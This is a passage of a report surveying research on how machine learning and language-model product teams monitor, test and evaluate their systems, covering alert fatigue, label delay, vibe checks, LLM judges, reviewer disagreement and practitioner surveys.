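Neither number shows whether the model has become less accurate, so it is hard to choose a threshold for an alert. The engineer in cloud computing said that nobody knew how to set one, and that companies now employed people to evaluate models continually instead. None of the 18 engineers had found a setting that caught the real problems without many false alarms.

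### From false alarms to silenced alerts

False alarms were the data problem the engineers discussed most. Nine engineers said their teams often attached alerts to every input and output column, which creates so many alerts that false alarms are likely.

Alerts went to the engineer on call, who was responsible for a model for one or two weeks at a time and opened a ticket for each problem. Ten engineers described a shared queue that often held more tickets than the team could deal with promptly. People who had investigated many harmless alerts came to expect the next one to be harmless too, and some teams eventually silenced alerts. Shankar and colleagues warn that silencing alerts could hide a real drop in performance, though they do not trace any particular failure to it.

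An engineer who worked on recommender systems said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and estimated that about 90 percent needed no immediate action. In several years, this engineer had only once had to get up at night to fix something critical. The 90 percent is one person's rough estimate and may include real faults that could wait, so more than 10 percent of alerts may have pointed to real faults.

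The manager in advertising described an internal tool that tried to reduce alert noise by showing the on-call engineer how people had responded to an alert before. To illustrate the tool's message, the manager gave the example of an alert that had appeared about 1,000 times and that people had ignored 45 percent of the time. These figures do not describe the team's alerts in general. Because the tool learns from what engineers did and not from whether the alert was correct, it will treat a useful alert as less important if tired engineers ignore it.

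A cybersecurity company was instead rewriting its alerts to flag only events worth fixing. This takes more work than silencing them, because someone has to review past alerts and decide which ones mattered.

In the journal version, Shankar and colleagues report that experienced engineers preferred to look through the alerts and filter them personally rather than silence them or reduce how often they arrived. Someone who knows a system's usual false alarms can notice when the pattern changes. New staff don't have this knowledge and found being on call frightening, so at the manager's company they first spent time on call alongside a colleague.

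Practitioners made similar complaints in more recent focus groups. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The groups came from six organisations, because two were from the same bank, although the paper's conclusion mentions seven.

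Six of the seven groups tracked statistics on their model's predictions, and five tracked its inputs. Two groups said that such broad monitoring produced many false alarms. A participant in one of them explained that it was easy to see a metric move, but that metrics "naturally go up or down". This group responded only when several signals changed together, such as when an input had more missing values and the predictions also shifted. This rule reduces false alarms but misses faults that change only one signal.

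Leest and colleagues also classed four of the seven groups as early-stage, meaning that the work is mostly manual, with basic tracking that teams rarely act on. Silenced alerts hardly feature in the results, perhaps because the researchers asked mainly what information teams used, or because people are reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they mute alerts.

### Waiting for the right answer

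A team could sort real alerts from false ones if it knew how accurate its model was that day, but it often doesn't because of label delay, the wait for the correct answers to check predictions against. Shankar and colleagues ranked the data problems in their interviews by how often they occurred, and label delay came first. The engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for labels and sometimes never received them. If a drift check raised an alert on a Monday, this engineer's team would have to decide what to do without knowing whether that day's predictions were worse than usual.

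Some companies paid people to supply the answers sooner. The language-processing company spent two to three years building a system for labelling live data by hand. The marketing company where another interviewee worked hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, the standard error of its score on 20 independent examples is 6.7 percentage points, so one day's labels would reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a small decline. After 30 days the team would have 600 labels and a standard error of about 1.2 points.

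Engineers who had worked on recommender systems said they did not have this problem, because users click on a suggestion or ignore it within moments. A method that works well for monitoring recommendations may therefore be of little use to a bank.

Two of the 2025 focus groups also complained of learning late whether predictions were right. Others could not tell whether a prediction was right once they had acted on it, as with the parcel sent by express. Two groups got around this by deliberately not acting on predictions for a small share of cases. The shop could do the same by ignoring the warnings for a random 1 percent of orders and counting how many arrived late. Two other groups could not do this because of regulations or the risk to their business.

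### Rules that outlast the people who wrote them

Many bounds depend on what one engineer knows. Suppose the person who set the shop's 40-kilogram limit leaves. Their successor can't tell from the code whether the limit comes from a carrier's contract, past data or a guess. When the shop starts selling furniture, the check raises false alarms, but the successor may be afraid to change it.

Shankar and colleagues report that, in five of the 18 interviews, when the engineer who had defined the bounds left, the remaining engineers had trouble interpreting them. The monitoring services that disappointed two engineers were meant partly to avoid this problem, since they did not need hand-written bounds, but the engineers couldn't interpret the services' statistics either. The website-building engineer said that some models were so old and poorly documented that it was hard to know what they should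 be doing, which also makes it hard to write useful checks for them.

Teams also added rules to correct a model's mistakes, and these accumulated. The language-processing company's model failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president because the name has many spellings. Relabelling the training data would have taken a lot of work, so an engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Another engineer said that even after a model improved, removing such rules was too risky because other parts of the system might depend on them.

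Three engineers mentioned hand-made inputs or data checks that had stopped working properly because the data slowly changed. One had sorted numeric values into ranges, but as the data changed, the boundaries between the ranges became useless and the predictions went wrong.

In five of the seven 2025 focus groups, much of the knowledge about what counted as a correct result had never been turned into rules. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant said, meaning that people elsewhere in the company got in touch when an output looked odd. This avoids the work of updating rules, but it depends on someone noticing the odd output.

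Two groups had written some of this knowledge down as automatic checks. One group knew that its model should give a positive answer in about 5 percent of cases, so a jump to 20 percent meant something was wrong with either the model or the population it was used on. A check like this needs no ground truth, and the next engineer can read the reason for it.

### Retraining instead of watching for drift

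Researchers write a lot about drift, so Shankar and colleagues were surprised that their interviewees did not worry much about the slow kind. Seven said that frequent retraining took care of it. When asked, the website-building engineer couldn't think of a good example of a problem caused by slow drift. The cybersecurity company retrained its model every day so that it would never be more than a day out of date.

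None of the engineers interviewed had a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain models, and the intervals ranged from hours to months. One engineer called the choice "finger to the wind". At another company, training took three to four hours, and the team started each run when the previous one finished.

Scheduled retraining is a sensible policy for a team whose training is inexpensive and whose labels arrive quickly. Unlike a drift check, it doesn't need a threshold or someone to investigate alerts. But the engineers' confidence is weak evidence that drift did no harm. The engineer in finance, one of the seven who relied on retraining, admitted having no idea how well the models performed on live data. When labels take two weeks to arrive, even a newly retrained model has learned nothing from the past two weeks.

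One of the 2025 focus groups had seen retraining make a model worse. The retrained model had adapted to a temporary event that affected its training data, and its performance fell when the event ended. The same could happen to the shop if a carrier went on strike for a week. A model retrained on that week's orders would predict long delays and keep warning customers after the drivers had returned to work. A drift check would alert the team to the change, but someone would still need to know about the strike to realise that the change was temporary.

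In two of the groups, this knowledge came from business analysts and other experts, who told the machine learning team about sales campaigns or supply problems. Teams had no systematic record of such events, so they had to ask about each alert separately.

### A bug that only a reader caught

The checks described so far look for unusual data or a drop in performance. A manager at a driverless-car company told Shankar and colleagues about an error that these checks would probably have missed. An engineer had written a large change to the code for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data, and the change flipped the ground truth. A colleague noticed the error during code review, before the release. The manager believed nothing else would have revealed it, because the model's accuracy would have fallen only slightly. The journal version of the paper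 describes the error as two swapped variables and adds that accuracy during training was high.

A similar mistake at the shop shows why such errors are hard to detect. Suppose engineers add altered copies of past orders to the training data, but their new code swaps the labels "late" and "on time" in the copies. A schema check passes because both labels are permitted. A drift check on live orders passes because those orders have not changed. If the correct originals outnumber the copies, the model still learns roughly the right pattern and does fairly well on held-out data. The team might conclude that the extra data did not help much.

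A unit test could have caught the shop's mistake by checking that each copy has the same label as its original, but someone would have had to think of that mistake in advance. Four of the 18 engineers had come across flipped labels, so this test is worth writing. Most of the other bugs in the interviews were specific to one team, such as a program that failed to remove apostrophes from text.

The manager was also one of the four engineers who felt that code review was not very useful. Both views can be right, because reviewers may find nothing important in most changes and still catch an error that every automatic check would miss. We can't tell from this story how often that happens. Engineers can only describe the silent errors that somebody found, so we don't know how many went unnoticed.

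In one case from the 2025 focus groups, the error did go live. A team combined two data sources, applied some filters, and noticed only months later that one filter had been removing a quarter of the data. The program had run without an error message the whole time. Checking the number of rows before and after each filter would have exposed the loss on the first day.

### Checks that replace a person looking

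Engineers often notice such errors while working in a notebook, because they see the data after every step. Once they turn the notebook into a program that runs by itself, nobody checks the data at each step. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about this move between December 2024 and March 2025. They use the term "oversight debt" for the automatic checks that engineers put off writing while they can inspect the data themselves, and that the team has to write before release.

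Three of the practitioners described data assertions, which are tests that stop or give a warning when a stated condition is false. They used these tests to check schemas and value ranges, and to confirm that not too many values were missing. After adding an input to a model, one team also used an assertion to confirm that the number of inputs had gone up by exactly one.

Two practitioners ran such tests without real customer data by generating mock data, artificial records that resemble the real ones. Mock data can show that code handles a missing weight correctly, but not how well a model will predict, because artificial records don't reproduce the size and patterns of the real data. Two others tested models before release on real data from successive weeks, to see how well the models performed under the kind of drift that would occur in use.

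One practitioner wrote checks that halted the pipeline when data was bad, so that no figures would reach the company's reports until someone fixed the problem. A halted pipeline is harder to ignore than an alert. A false alarm is also more disruptive, because it stops the reports when nothing is wrong. Halting therefore suits hard errors, where the rule is clear, better than drift, where teams struggle to set a threshold.

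The practitioners also worried that their work on tests would be wasted. They said that machine learning technology changed substantially every three or four years, and tests built around one framework or type of model may then need extensive rework. Teams may therefore have to rebuild checks that still work, which is a different maintenance problem from the forgotten bounds in Shankar's interviews, where the data and staff changed but the checks stayed the same. A data assertion about parcel weights should still be usable after a change of model, but a test of one model's internal workings may not be.

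One company set up automatic alerts for data discrepancies only after a near miss. To save time, its developers had decided not to tell the operations team about certain changes, one of which altered a database query that supplied the model's data. Nothing crashed, but the data was wrong and began to affect business decisions. The practitioner who told the story said the damage could have come close to millions of euros.

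All 13 practitioners worked in Europe, about a third of them in universities, and their median experience was four years. Shankar's engineers were mostly American and more experienced, and the researchers asked them different questions, so comparing the two studies can't show whether teams tested more in 2025 than in 2022. Despite these differences, both groups ran similar basic data checks and had similar trouble with errors that cause no crash.

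### What Axis found in 180 studies

Engineers might avoid some of this work if researchers had already published suitable checks. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes how Axis Communications, a Swedish company, tested this with researchers from Lund University and the research institute RISE. The Axis team develops software that counts people in camera images of places such as shopping centres. The team already ran regression tests of different sizes after code changes, every night and every week, and scored the software separately for each location.

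Four Axis employees and four researchers discussed what the company needed, and the researchers turned this into 12 questions. The group ranked "How to test the dataset?" first. This included how to find wrongly labelled images and how to tell whether the images covered enough different situations. The researchers then went through 180 studies of machine learning testing from three earlier literature reviews. They judged 35 to be possibly relevant to the top question, compared with 68 on how to generate new test cases. They read the 35 more closely and excluded methods that did not test data or would not work for Axis's images and models, which left five.

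None of the five studies was a perfect match. One proposed deliberately adding faults to the training data or the program to see whether the test data would reveal them. The Axis employees liked the idea but doubted that it would work at their scale. The study had tried it on small public collections of images, some only 32 by 32 pixels. Axis had between 100,000 and 10 million images, many in full high definition, which has about 2,000 times as many pixels. None of the five studies explained how to find wrongly labelled images.

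The result reflects one team's needs. A company that worked with tables of customer data would have kept some of the studies that Axis excluded. The three literature reviews also covered research only up to about 2020. Another team at Axis, which needed a way to choose what new data to collect, tried a method from one of the five studies and then settled on a different one, designed to find wrongly labelled data. Pleiss and colleagues had published this second method in 2020, too late for the reviews to include it.

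## Interviews with teams that build on language models

Teams that build products on language models often can't say what the correct output would be. The Axis team's images each had a correct answer, the number of people in the image, even though the team struggled to find the wrongly labelled ones. Suppose the online shop adds an assistant to its website, and a customer writes that a parcel is four days late and asks what to do. The assistant could report where the parcel is, offer a refund or ask for the order number. Any of these could be a good reply, and each could be worded in thousands of ways.

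Label delay ends when the parcel arrives, but no later event will show which reply to the customer was right. The team could store a good reply and compare new ones with it, but a reply that doesn't match may be just as good. Some of the engineers in Parnin's interviews stored several acceptable replies, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Parts of a reply can still have ground truth. If the assistant tells customers they have 30 days to report damage and the shop's policy allows 14, the reply is wrong however well it reads. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes Meta's work on agents that answer customers for many merchants. The same statement can be true for one merchant and false for another, so whoever checks it needs that merchant's price list and procedures.

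Comparing outputs with stored answers suited many earlier products better. In *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine learning practitioners, ten of whom kept test sets with the outputs they expected. One, at a voice assistant company, ran tests before every release using lists of sentences with common typing errors, each paired with valid outputs.

### How 19 practitioners judged their products

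Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on language model products in fields such as healthcare, law, education and car voice systems. Their organisations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most interviewees built on another company's model instead of training their own, and fewer than half were software engineers or data scientists.

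| How they evaluated the product | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|
| User feedback | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| LLM judge in active use (one kind of automated test) | 3 |

In a vibe check, someone tries the product and judges by feel whether the output is good. The 12 practitioners who did this put in very different amounts of work, and most found it hard to explain what they did. One exception, a designer working on a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, considered whether each line sounded like a real person when spoken, and entered marks in a huge spreadsheet. Another practitioner looked quickly at some output to decide what mattered, then generated a larger sample with different models and settings for users to rate.

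Many practitioners doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One, who worked on legal research, pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several possible errors occurred. Watching people use the product revealed more. In some sessions, users were delighted by behavior the engineers considered a bug, because the product had done what the users wanted.

None of the 19 ran large public benchmark suites, such as the exam-style questions of MMLU, to evaluate a product in use. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose. Several did consult public rankings when choosing a model. Rankings can help a team narrow a long list of models to a few, even though they don't show how any of those models would handle the product's own tasks, such as answering a complaint about a parcel.

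The three who used LLM judges had them check, for example, whether the retrieved documents supported a chatbot's answers. A broader definition of a judge could also include a researcher at an educational company who had a model point out strong and weak passages in its output but made the final decision personally. At Microsoft, about half of the survey respondents had at least tried an LLM judge.

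### From a bad score to a repair

Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap". For example, the shop's assistant tells a customer that they have 30 days to make a damage claim, when the limit is 14. Before the model wrote this reply, a search program retrieved passages from the shop's documents, and the product sent them to the model with the customer's question and the prompt.

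When a reply gives the wrong limit, the search may have retrieved last year's policy, the prompt may contain an old sample reply that mentions 30 days, or the model may have ignored the right passage and given a limit that is common at other shops. A check that marks the reply as wrong doesn't show which of these happened.

An engineer can look for the cause by changing one part at a time. If the assistant answers correctly once the engineer pastes in the current policy by hand, the search was at fault. If the reply is still 30 days, the engineer can remove the sample reply from the prompt, then try another model. Each trial needs several runs because the replies vary. Faults can also depend on a combination of parts, for instance if the model fails to use the policy only when the prompt is long. Someone would have to judge 180 replies to a single question to test every combination of three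 prompts, three search settings and two models with ten runs each.

Comments from people can be even harder to trace to a cause. One team showed its training chatbot to a young woman who found it patronising. The team believed her but didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the persona in the prompt.

Another possible cause, according to Luo and Gao, is that the merchant never supplied the fact. If the shop's documents don't mention damage claims, no change to the prompt will help. Meta's system therefore separates failures where the agent had the information, which engineers can work on, from failures where it did not, which only the merchant can fix.

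The cause of a problem is easier to find when the problem appears right after a change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the example of a team with a golden set, a small collection of test inputs with known good outputs or required properties. The team reruns the set before releasing a new prompt and finds that the model follows the citation rules less often. The new prompt puts more emphasis on being helpful, so the model answers confidently even when its sources are insufficient. The team adds an instruction to decline when they are, then runs the set again.

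van der Maden and colleagues likewise advise teams to change one thing at a time and write down the effect. This doesn't explain faults that were there from the start. It also fails when the supplier updates the model while the team changes nothing, a problem that engineers described to Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*.

The gap probably isn't entirely new. The engineers in Shankar's interviews often couldn't tell whether a drift alert mattered, let alone what to do about it, although van der Maden and colleagues say that in earlier machine learning such an alert led to a clear action such as retraining. Language model products make the problem worse by adding more parts that could be at fault.

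Some of the difficulty lies in deciding how to respond to a score. One practitioner asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how well the source documents support its answers. The best reply was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product. Better diagnosis would not have helped, because nobody had decided what a bad score should lead to.

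Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show what this costs with a simple economic model in which an evaluation has value only if its result can change what the company repairs. Suppose the shop's assistant has one fault that costs 1,000 euros a week and another that costs 400, and the engineers have time to repair one. If they choose at random, they save 700 euros a week on average. An evaluation that identifies the more expensive fault raises this to 1,000, so it is worth 300 euros a week before subtracting its own cost. If it shows only that the assistant performs badly, the engineers still have to guess, and the evaluation is worth nothing.

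### Necessary adaptation or passing stage

van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, at least in some settings, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. They give four reasons:

- Teams use general-purpose models for specific jobs, so public benchmarks reveal little about their product.
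- Outputs vary, and users can reasonably disagree about which are good.
- Familiar metrics such as accuracy don't match what users experience in open-ended conversations.
- New evaluation tools take more time to learn than many teams think they are worth.

The last reason is weaker than the others. If teams rely on intuition because the tools are hard to use, they may stop when the tools improve.

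Other researchers take the opposing view, that informal judgement is a stage teams should outgrow. Zhou and colleagues, whose study of text generation predates ChatGPT, described an "in-between phase" in which people used whatever metrics they could find. Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, take a similar position in *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026). They interviewed eight engineers who build AI applications and found that the engineers often tried a prototype themselves, released it, and then relied on user feedback and usage figures. Sokolov and colleagues attribute this to a lack of machine learning training. Their remedy is a tool that lets engineers save an example from a run and test it again later, much like a unit test.

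JetBrains has a commercial interest in this explanation. Four weeks after a promotional campaign began, 26 percent of the people who had installed the tool were still using it. But that version only recorded what an assistant did at each step and had no evaluation functions yet, so the figure can't show whether engineers would adopt systematic tests.

The 2023 interviews also give some reason to doubt that language models made vibe checks necessary. Eleven of the 18 practitioners told Cabrera and colleagues that they made up their own inputs to look for failures. One recorded some speech, sent it to several transcription services and picked the service whose output seemed best. A transcript can be compared with the words that were spoken, so people may rely on feel simply because it is quick.

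Many people who test models informally also want more systematic methods. Eleven of the 19 practitioners in the 2025 interviews were trying to turn their informal methods into reusable ones. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical users, and found that 82 percent had vibe-tested models. When asked, 83 percent were interested in tools to make the process more structured or automatic.

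Itzhak and colleagues then built a program that imitates a vibe check. It rewrites benchmark coding problems to suit a particular kind of user, and an LLM judge compares two models' answers from that user's point of view. For a beginner, one model won 3 percent of its comparisons with another on the original problems and 77 percent on the personalised ones. It won 6 percent when the problems were rewritten without being personalised. A standard benchmark can therefore rank the wrong model higher for a particular user, and a vibe check might reveal this. But the judge was imitating a beginner, and real beginners might choose differently.

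Both sides would expect teams to use vibe checks at this point, so finding them in study after study doesn't settle the argument. To settle it, researchers could ask teams with similar products to build a test set that grows with every failure, then randomly choose half of them to stop their vibe checks. If those teams' users met serious faults more often over the next six months than the other teams' users did, the vibe checks must have been catching faults that the tests missed. If not, teams with a good test set could do without vibe checks. Following teams for several years would also show whether they choose to drop vibe checks as their tests improve. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest long-term studies and direct observation.

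Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners before running a small experiment in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. The practitioners relied on gut feeling after small changes to a prompt and used formal evaluation when they needed firm numbers. At one company, three developers tried about 100 queries in sessions of one to two hours and approved the prompt if the results looked good. At another, staff had time to review outputs only about once a month.

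Lee and Kahng then built a system that suggests difficult inputs and asks the user to mark bad responses and explain what is wrong with them. It generates similar cases for the user to label, adds them to a test set, and reruns the whole set after each change to the prompt. In a study with 16 people, the system led to more detailed prompts and larger test sets than a simpler baseline did, and the model's behaviour came closer to what participants intended.

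This result supports keeping a test set, but the participants still had to decide which responses were acceptable, and the system stored their judgements for reuse. The study also took place in a laboratory, so it can't show whether customers would have encountered fewer faults.

### When reviewers disagree

When human judgement replaces ground truth, it matters whether two people would give the same verdict. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches and scored nine aspects of each recording, such as pauses, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch, and a second joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

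The second reviewer's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's on the same batches. The agent improved by only 0.53 standard deviations over the period, so a recording's score depended more on who reviewed it than on whether it came from March or August.

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

score = θ + γ + ε

Here θ is the agent's reliability at the time, γ is the reviewer's tendency to score high or low, and ε is everything particular to that recording. When a new reviewer joins, the average of γ changes, and so does the average score. In the batch of 10 August, the second reviewer scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43 percent, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The agent had improved by 0.48 since early May, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

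The gap between the two reviewers varied by question, so adding a fixed amount to the stricter reviewer's scores would not make them agree. They were 1.40 standard deviations apart on pauses, where they had to decide how long was too long, but largely agreed on whether the video froze. The reviewer who gave lower scores overall was 2.2 percentage points less likely to report a critical failure. Teams can reduce disagreement by asking reviewers whether a particular event happened, but this is hard to do for qualities such as tone.

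The study covers one agent and relies mainly on two reviewers, so other pairs might agree more closely. It also can't show which of the two was right. Zhang and Esposito could distinguish differences between the reviewers from changes in the agent only because both reviewers had scored recordings in the same batches, and they recommend that companies arrange such overlap deliberately. An engineer who does vibe checks alone has nobody to compare with, and may mistake a change in their own standards for a change in the product.

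Luo and Gao compared reviewers' verdicts with labels that independent auditors had checked. For one of Meta's agents, the auditors agreed with only 51.3 percent of the reviewers' verdicts that a customer's task was complete. The reviewers recognised 73.1 percent of the tasks that were complete. An LLM judge scored 66.7 and 53.8 percent on the same two measures. Having a reviewer and the judge label each conversation separately, then sending disagreements to a second reviewer, gave the best results, 71.4 and 76.9 percent. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, so the size of this method's advantage is uncertain.

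The same study shows why teams need to check an LLM judge before trusting it. Meta's judge had been in use for more than a year before anyone compared its verdicts on live conversations with audited labels. To measure how well it detected failures caused by the agent, Luo and Gao subtracted the share of sound conversations it flagged from the share of faulty ones it flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. Meta's judge scored −0.022, even though its component tests had looked acceptable all along. After repeated audits and revisions, it scored 0.55.

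### Whether habits had changed by 2026

None of these 2026 studies interviewed the 2025 participants again. The closest comparison is with Lyu and colleagues, who interviewed 20 people between February and May 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 interviews. All 20 built AI agents for software engineering, such as agents that write or repair code, and 15 worked at large technology companies.

These engineers increasingly decided early on how to evaluate an agent, and used the results to guide each change. One described building benchmarks for "almost every feature", with help from a research team. At another company, data scientists ran evaluations after every deployment. In the 2025 interviews, by contrast, most of the practitioners trying to formalise their methods had made less progress than they wanted, and one said evaluation had not influenced the design at all.

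The difference may be due more to who took part than to the year. Large technology companies can afford staff for evaluation. Code is also easier to check than conversation, because engineers can run it to see whether it works.

Even with these advantages, 18 of the 20 said they had no trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. A better solution could fail existing tests that reflected outdated expectations, and code that passed might still be hard to maintain. One engineer ran the same agent twice, got different scores, and concluded that "the regression test itself is broken". Another said that public benchmarks became useless within about three months because companies optimised their agents for them. Running a full evaluation after every code change cost too much, so some teams tested a representative subset. They also preferred exact automated checks and used LLM judges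 only where they had to.

Other interview studies are smaller. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a November review of the field, lists one based on interviews with ten practitioners from a single organisation about testing agents. Two more are based on interviews with eight and twelve practitioners about developing and debugging multi-agent systems. They describe what engineers find difficult, but can't show whether any check has become more common.

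The evidence of change comes mainly from well-funded teams that build coding agents. The eight engineers whom Sokolov and colleagues interviewed were more like the 2025 group than like these teams, and they often released a product with no testing beyond trying it themselves.

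## Surveys that count how many teams run each check

To find out how common a check is, researchers have to ask many teams the same question. Since 2020, several surveys have done this across more than one company. Some of their results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, 77 percent of practitioners said they monitored their machine learning systems, while respondents in another estimated on average that fewer than half of the models in use had any monitoring. To interpret such figures, a reader needs to know who answered, how the question was worded, and what each percentage is a percentage of.

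### A ranking of 29 practices

The 2020 survey by Serban and colleagues covers the widest range of checks, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the wide use of large language models. The researchers collected 29 recommended practices from research papers, company guides and blog posts, then asked members of machine learning teams how far their team followed each one. Of the 313 usable responses, more came from Europe than from any other region, and more came from technology companies and research labs than from other kinds of organisation.

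To avoid relying on a single definition of use, the researchers ranked every practice three times, each time counting more of the possible answers as use, and averaged the ranks. The table shows the calculation for sanity checks on external data, such as checking that the weights a carrier reports are plausible.

| Answers counted as use | Share of respondents | Rank among 29 practices |
|---|---|---|
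| "Completely" | 9.62% | 22 |
| "Completely" or "mostly" | 34.04% | 23 |
| "Completely", "mostly" or "partially" | 65.92% | 19 |

The average of the three ranks is 21.3, which put these checks 22nd overall. By subtraction, about 24 percent of respondents answered "mostly" and 32 percent "partially". The remaining 34 percent ran no such checks. The practice is to check all external sources, so a team that checks nine out of ten can't truthfully answer "completely".

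The next table gives the overall ranks of the practices closest to the checks in this report, with 1 as the most widely used.

| Practice | Rank |
|---|---|
| Express the training goal as a metric that is easy to measure | 1 |
| Continuously measure model quality during training | 4 |
| Continuously monitor released models | 12 |
| Check for skews between models | 17 |
| Check that input data is complete, balanced and well distributed | 18 |
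| Have a colleague review training scripts | 20 |
| Run sanity checks on all external data | 22 |
| Test all feature code | 23 |
| Try new models in a shadow stage | 25 |
| Run automated regression tests | 27 |

Ranks don't show how far apart two practices are. With 313 respondents, a share of 34 percent has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so practices next to each other in the ranking could easily change places in a new sample. Measuring a model's quality (4th) and running regression tests (27th) are much too far apart to change places in this way.

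Teams probably measure their models so often because engineers need a score to tell whether a new version is better than the last. They can skip testing the data or the feature code, because a learning algorithm will still produce a model from faulty inputs.

Later answers to an open question fit this explanation. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports 128 answers from practitioners about which properties of a model they tested. Accuracy and similar measures of prediction quality dominated. Latency (how long a model takes to respond) and bias each made up about 6 percent of the answers, or roughly eight mentions. But the question about what people usually test was worded "do you (or should you)", so the answers mix what respondents tested with what they thought they should test.

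Machine learning teams may not know the habits of ordinary software engineering, but that can't fully explain the low ranks, because other traditional practices were common. Using a shared platform for code ranked 8th, and working from a common list of tasks ranked 9th. Serban and colleagues note that the least used practices tend to take more effort and knowledge, and that testing is a known problem in traditional software too.

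Respondents in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) blamed habits and deadlines for insufficient testing. Continuous integration means automatically building and testing software after each change. Asked how to improve testing, one practitioner said it is "often not part of data science team's culture to even write tests". Another advised managers to allow time for tests when setting deadlines.

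Teams that lacked one check were also more likely to lack others. The rank correlation between testing feature code and running regression tests was 0.37. The correlation between monitoring released models and logging their predictions was 0.51, perhaps because a team that has built the infrastructure for one can add the other with little extra work.

Serban and colleagues also asked respondents to rate the quality of their team's software. They trained statistical models to predict this rating from a team's practices, then calculated how much each practice contributed to the prediction. Regression tests ranked near the bottom for use, but Serban's later slides, *Engineering best practices for machine learning*, list them among the three most influential practices. As with Microsoft's maturity index, however, the same person reported both the team's practices and its software quality. A well-run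 team might also have regression tests and good software without the tests being the reason.

### Practices that don't apply

Research organisations followed fewer of the practices than technology companies did. The rates were similar once Serban and colleagues left out the deployment practices. Many research teams build prototypes that never reach users, so they have no released model to monitor.

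Six of the 29 practices concern deployment, so they don't apply to a research lab that deploys nothing. Suppose such a lab and a company each follow 12 of the other 23 practices, and the company also follows four of the deployment practices. The company's overall rate is 16 out of 29, or 55 percent, and the lab's is 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. The lab appears less careful, even though it follows as many of the practices that apply to both as the company does.

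The result shows only that research teams used the other practices about as much as other teams did. Use of several checks was low overall, so research teams didn't necessarily test their data and code well. The researchers also compared averages over many practices, so a research lab could have run fewer regression tests than a company but shared its results more.

Larger and more experienced teams followed more practices, although adoption fell slightly among teams with over five years' experience. Serban and colleagues suggest that early starters may not know about newer practices. North American respondents also reported higher rates than people elsewhere. A survey with many replies from large American technology companies would therefore produce higher figures than one that mainly reached small European teams, even if teams' practices had not changed between the two surveys.

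### What the same researchers asked later

The researchers kept collecting replies, and by the time of Serban's slides more than 400 practitioners had taken part. The list had grown from 29 practices to 45, including 14 new ones on trustworthiness, such as testing training data for social bias and having an outsider audit the application. Serban concludes that practitioners were not adopting the trustworthiness practices, even though policymakers were paying attention to them.

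The slides also list the 29 original practices in exactly the same order as the 2020 paper. They almost certainly reuse that paper's ranking, so the match isn't evidence that a second survey confirmed the first.

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues continued the work on the catalogue in *The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* (2022). *Software engineering practices for machine learning* (2024) added assessments of individual teams. According to the slides, the researchers based these assessments on item response theory, a method for scoring exams. An exam question that few people answer correctly counts as difficult, and a person who answers difficult questions correctly gets a high ability score. The assessments treat practices as the questions and teams as the people answering them.

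This works if teams skip a practice because it is hard, but less well if they drop it for other reasons. A team that ran a drift check for a year and switched it off after dozens of false alarms would answer "not at all", as would a team that never managed to write one. Both teams' estimated ability would fall by the same amount, although the first team knows more about drift checks.

### People who monitor, and models that have monitoring

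More recent surveys have focused on what happens after release. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) is based on usable replies from 91 practitioners in 11 countries. The researchers recruited 63 through social media, mostly by messaging people on LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. More than three quarters of the practitioners lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States.

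Of the 91, 77 percent said that they monitored machine learning systems in use. The researchers asked this group how they did it:

| Main method | Share of all respondents | Share of those who monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 47% | 61% |
| Manual | 19% | 25% |
| User feedback | 9% | 12% |
| A combination | 2% | 3% |
| No monitoring | 23% | – |

The middle column gives the figures as the paper reports them, which add up to the 77 percent who monitor and the 23 percent who don't. About 61 percent of the people who monitor use automation, as shown in the right-hand column, which divides each figure by 77. The middle column's figure for automation is below half because it is a percentage of everyone, including those who don't monitor.

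Even an automated monitor may not check the model. Respondents described monitoring prediction quality and drift, but also response times, memory use, crashes and the cost of calls to a language model. Someone who tracks only server load could therefore truthfully say that they monitor a machine learning system. Most of the monitors in Microsoft's incident records also didn't check the model.

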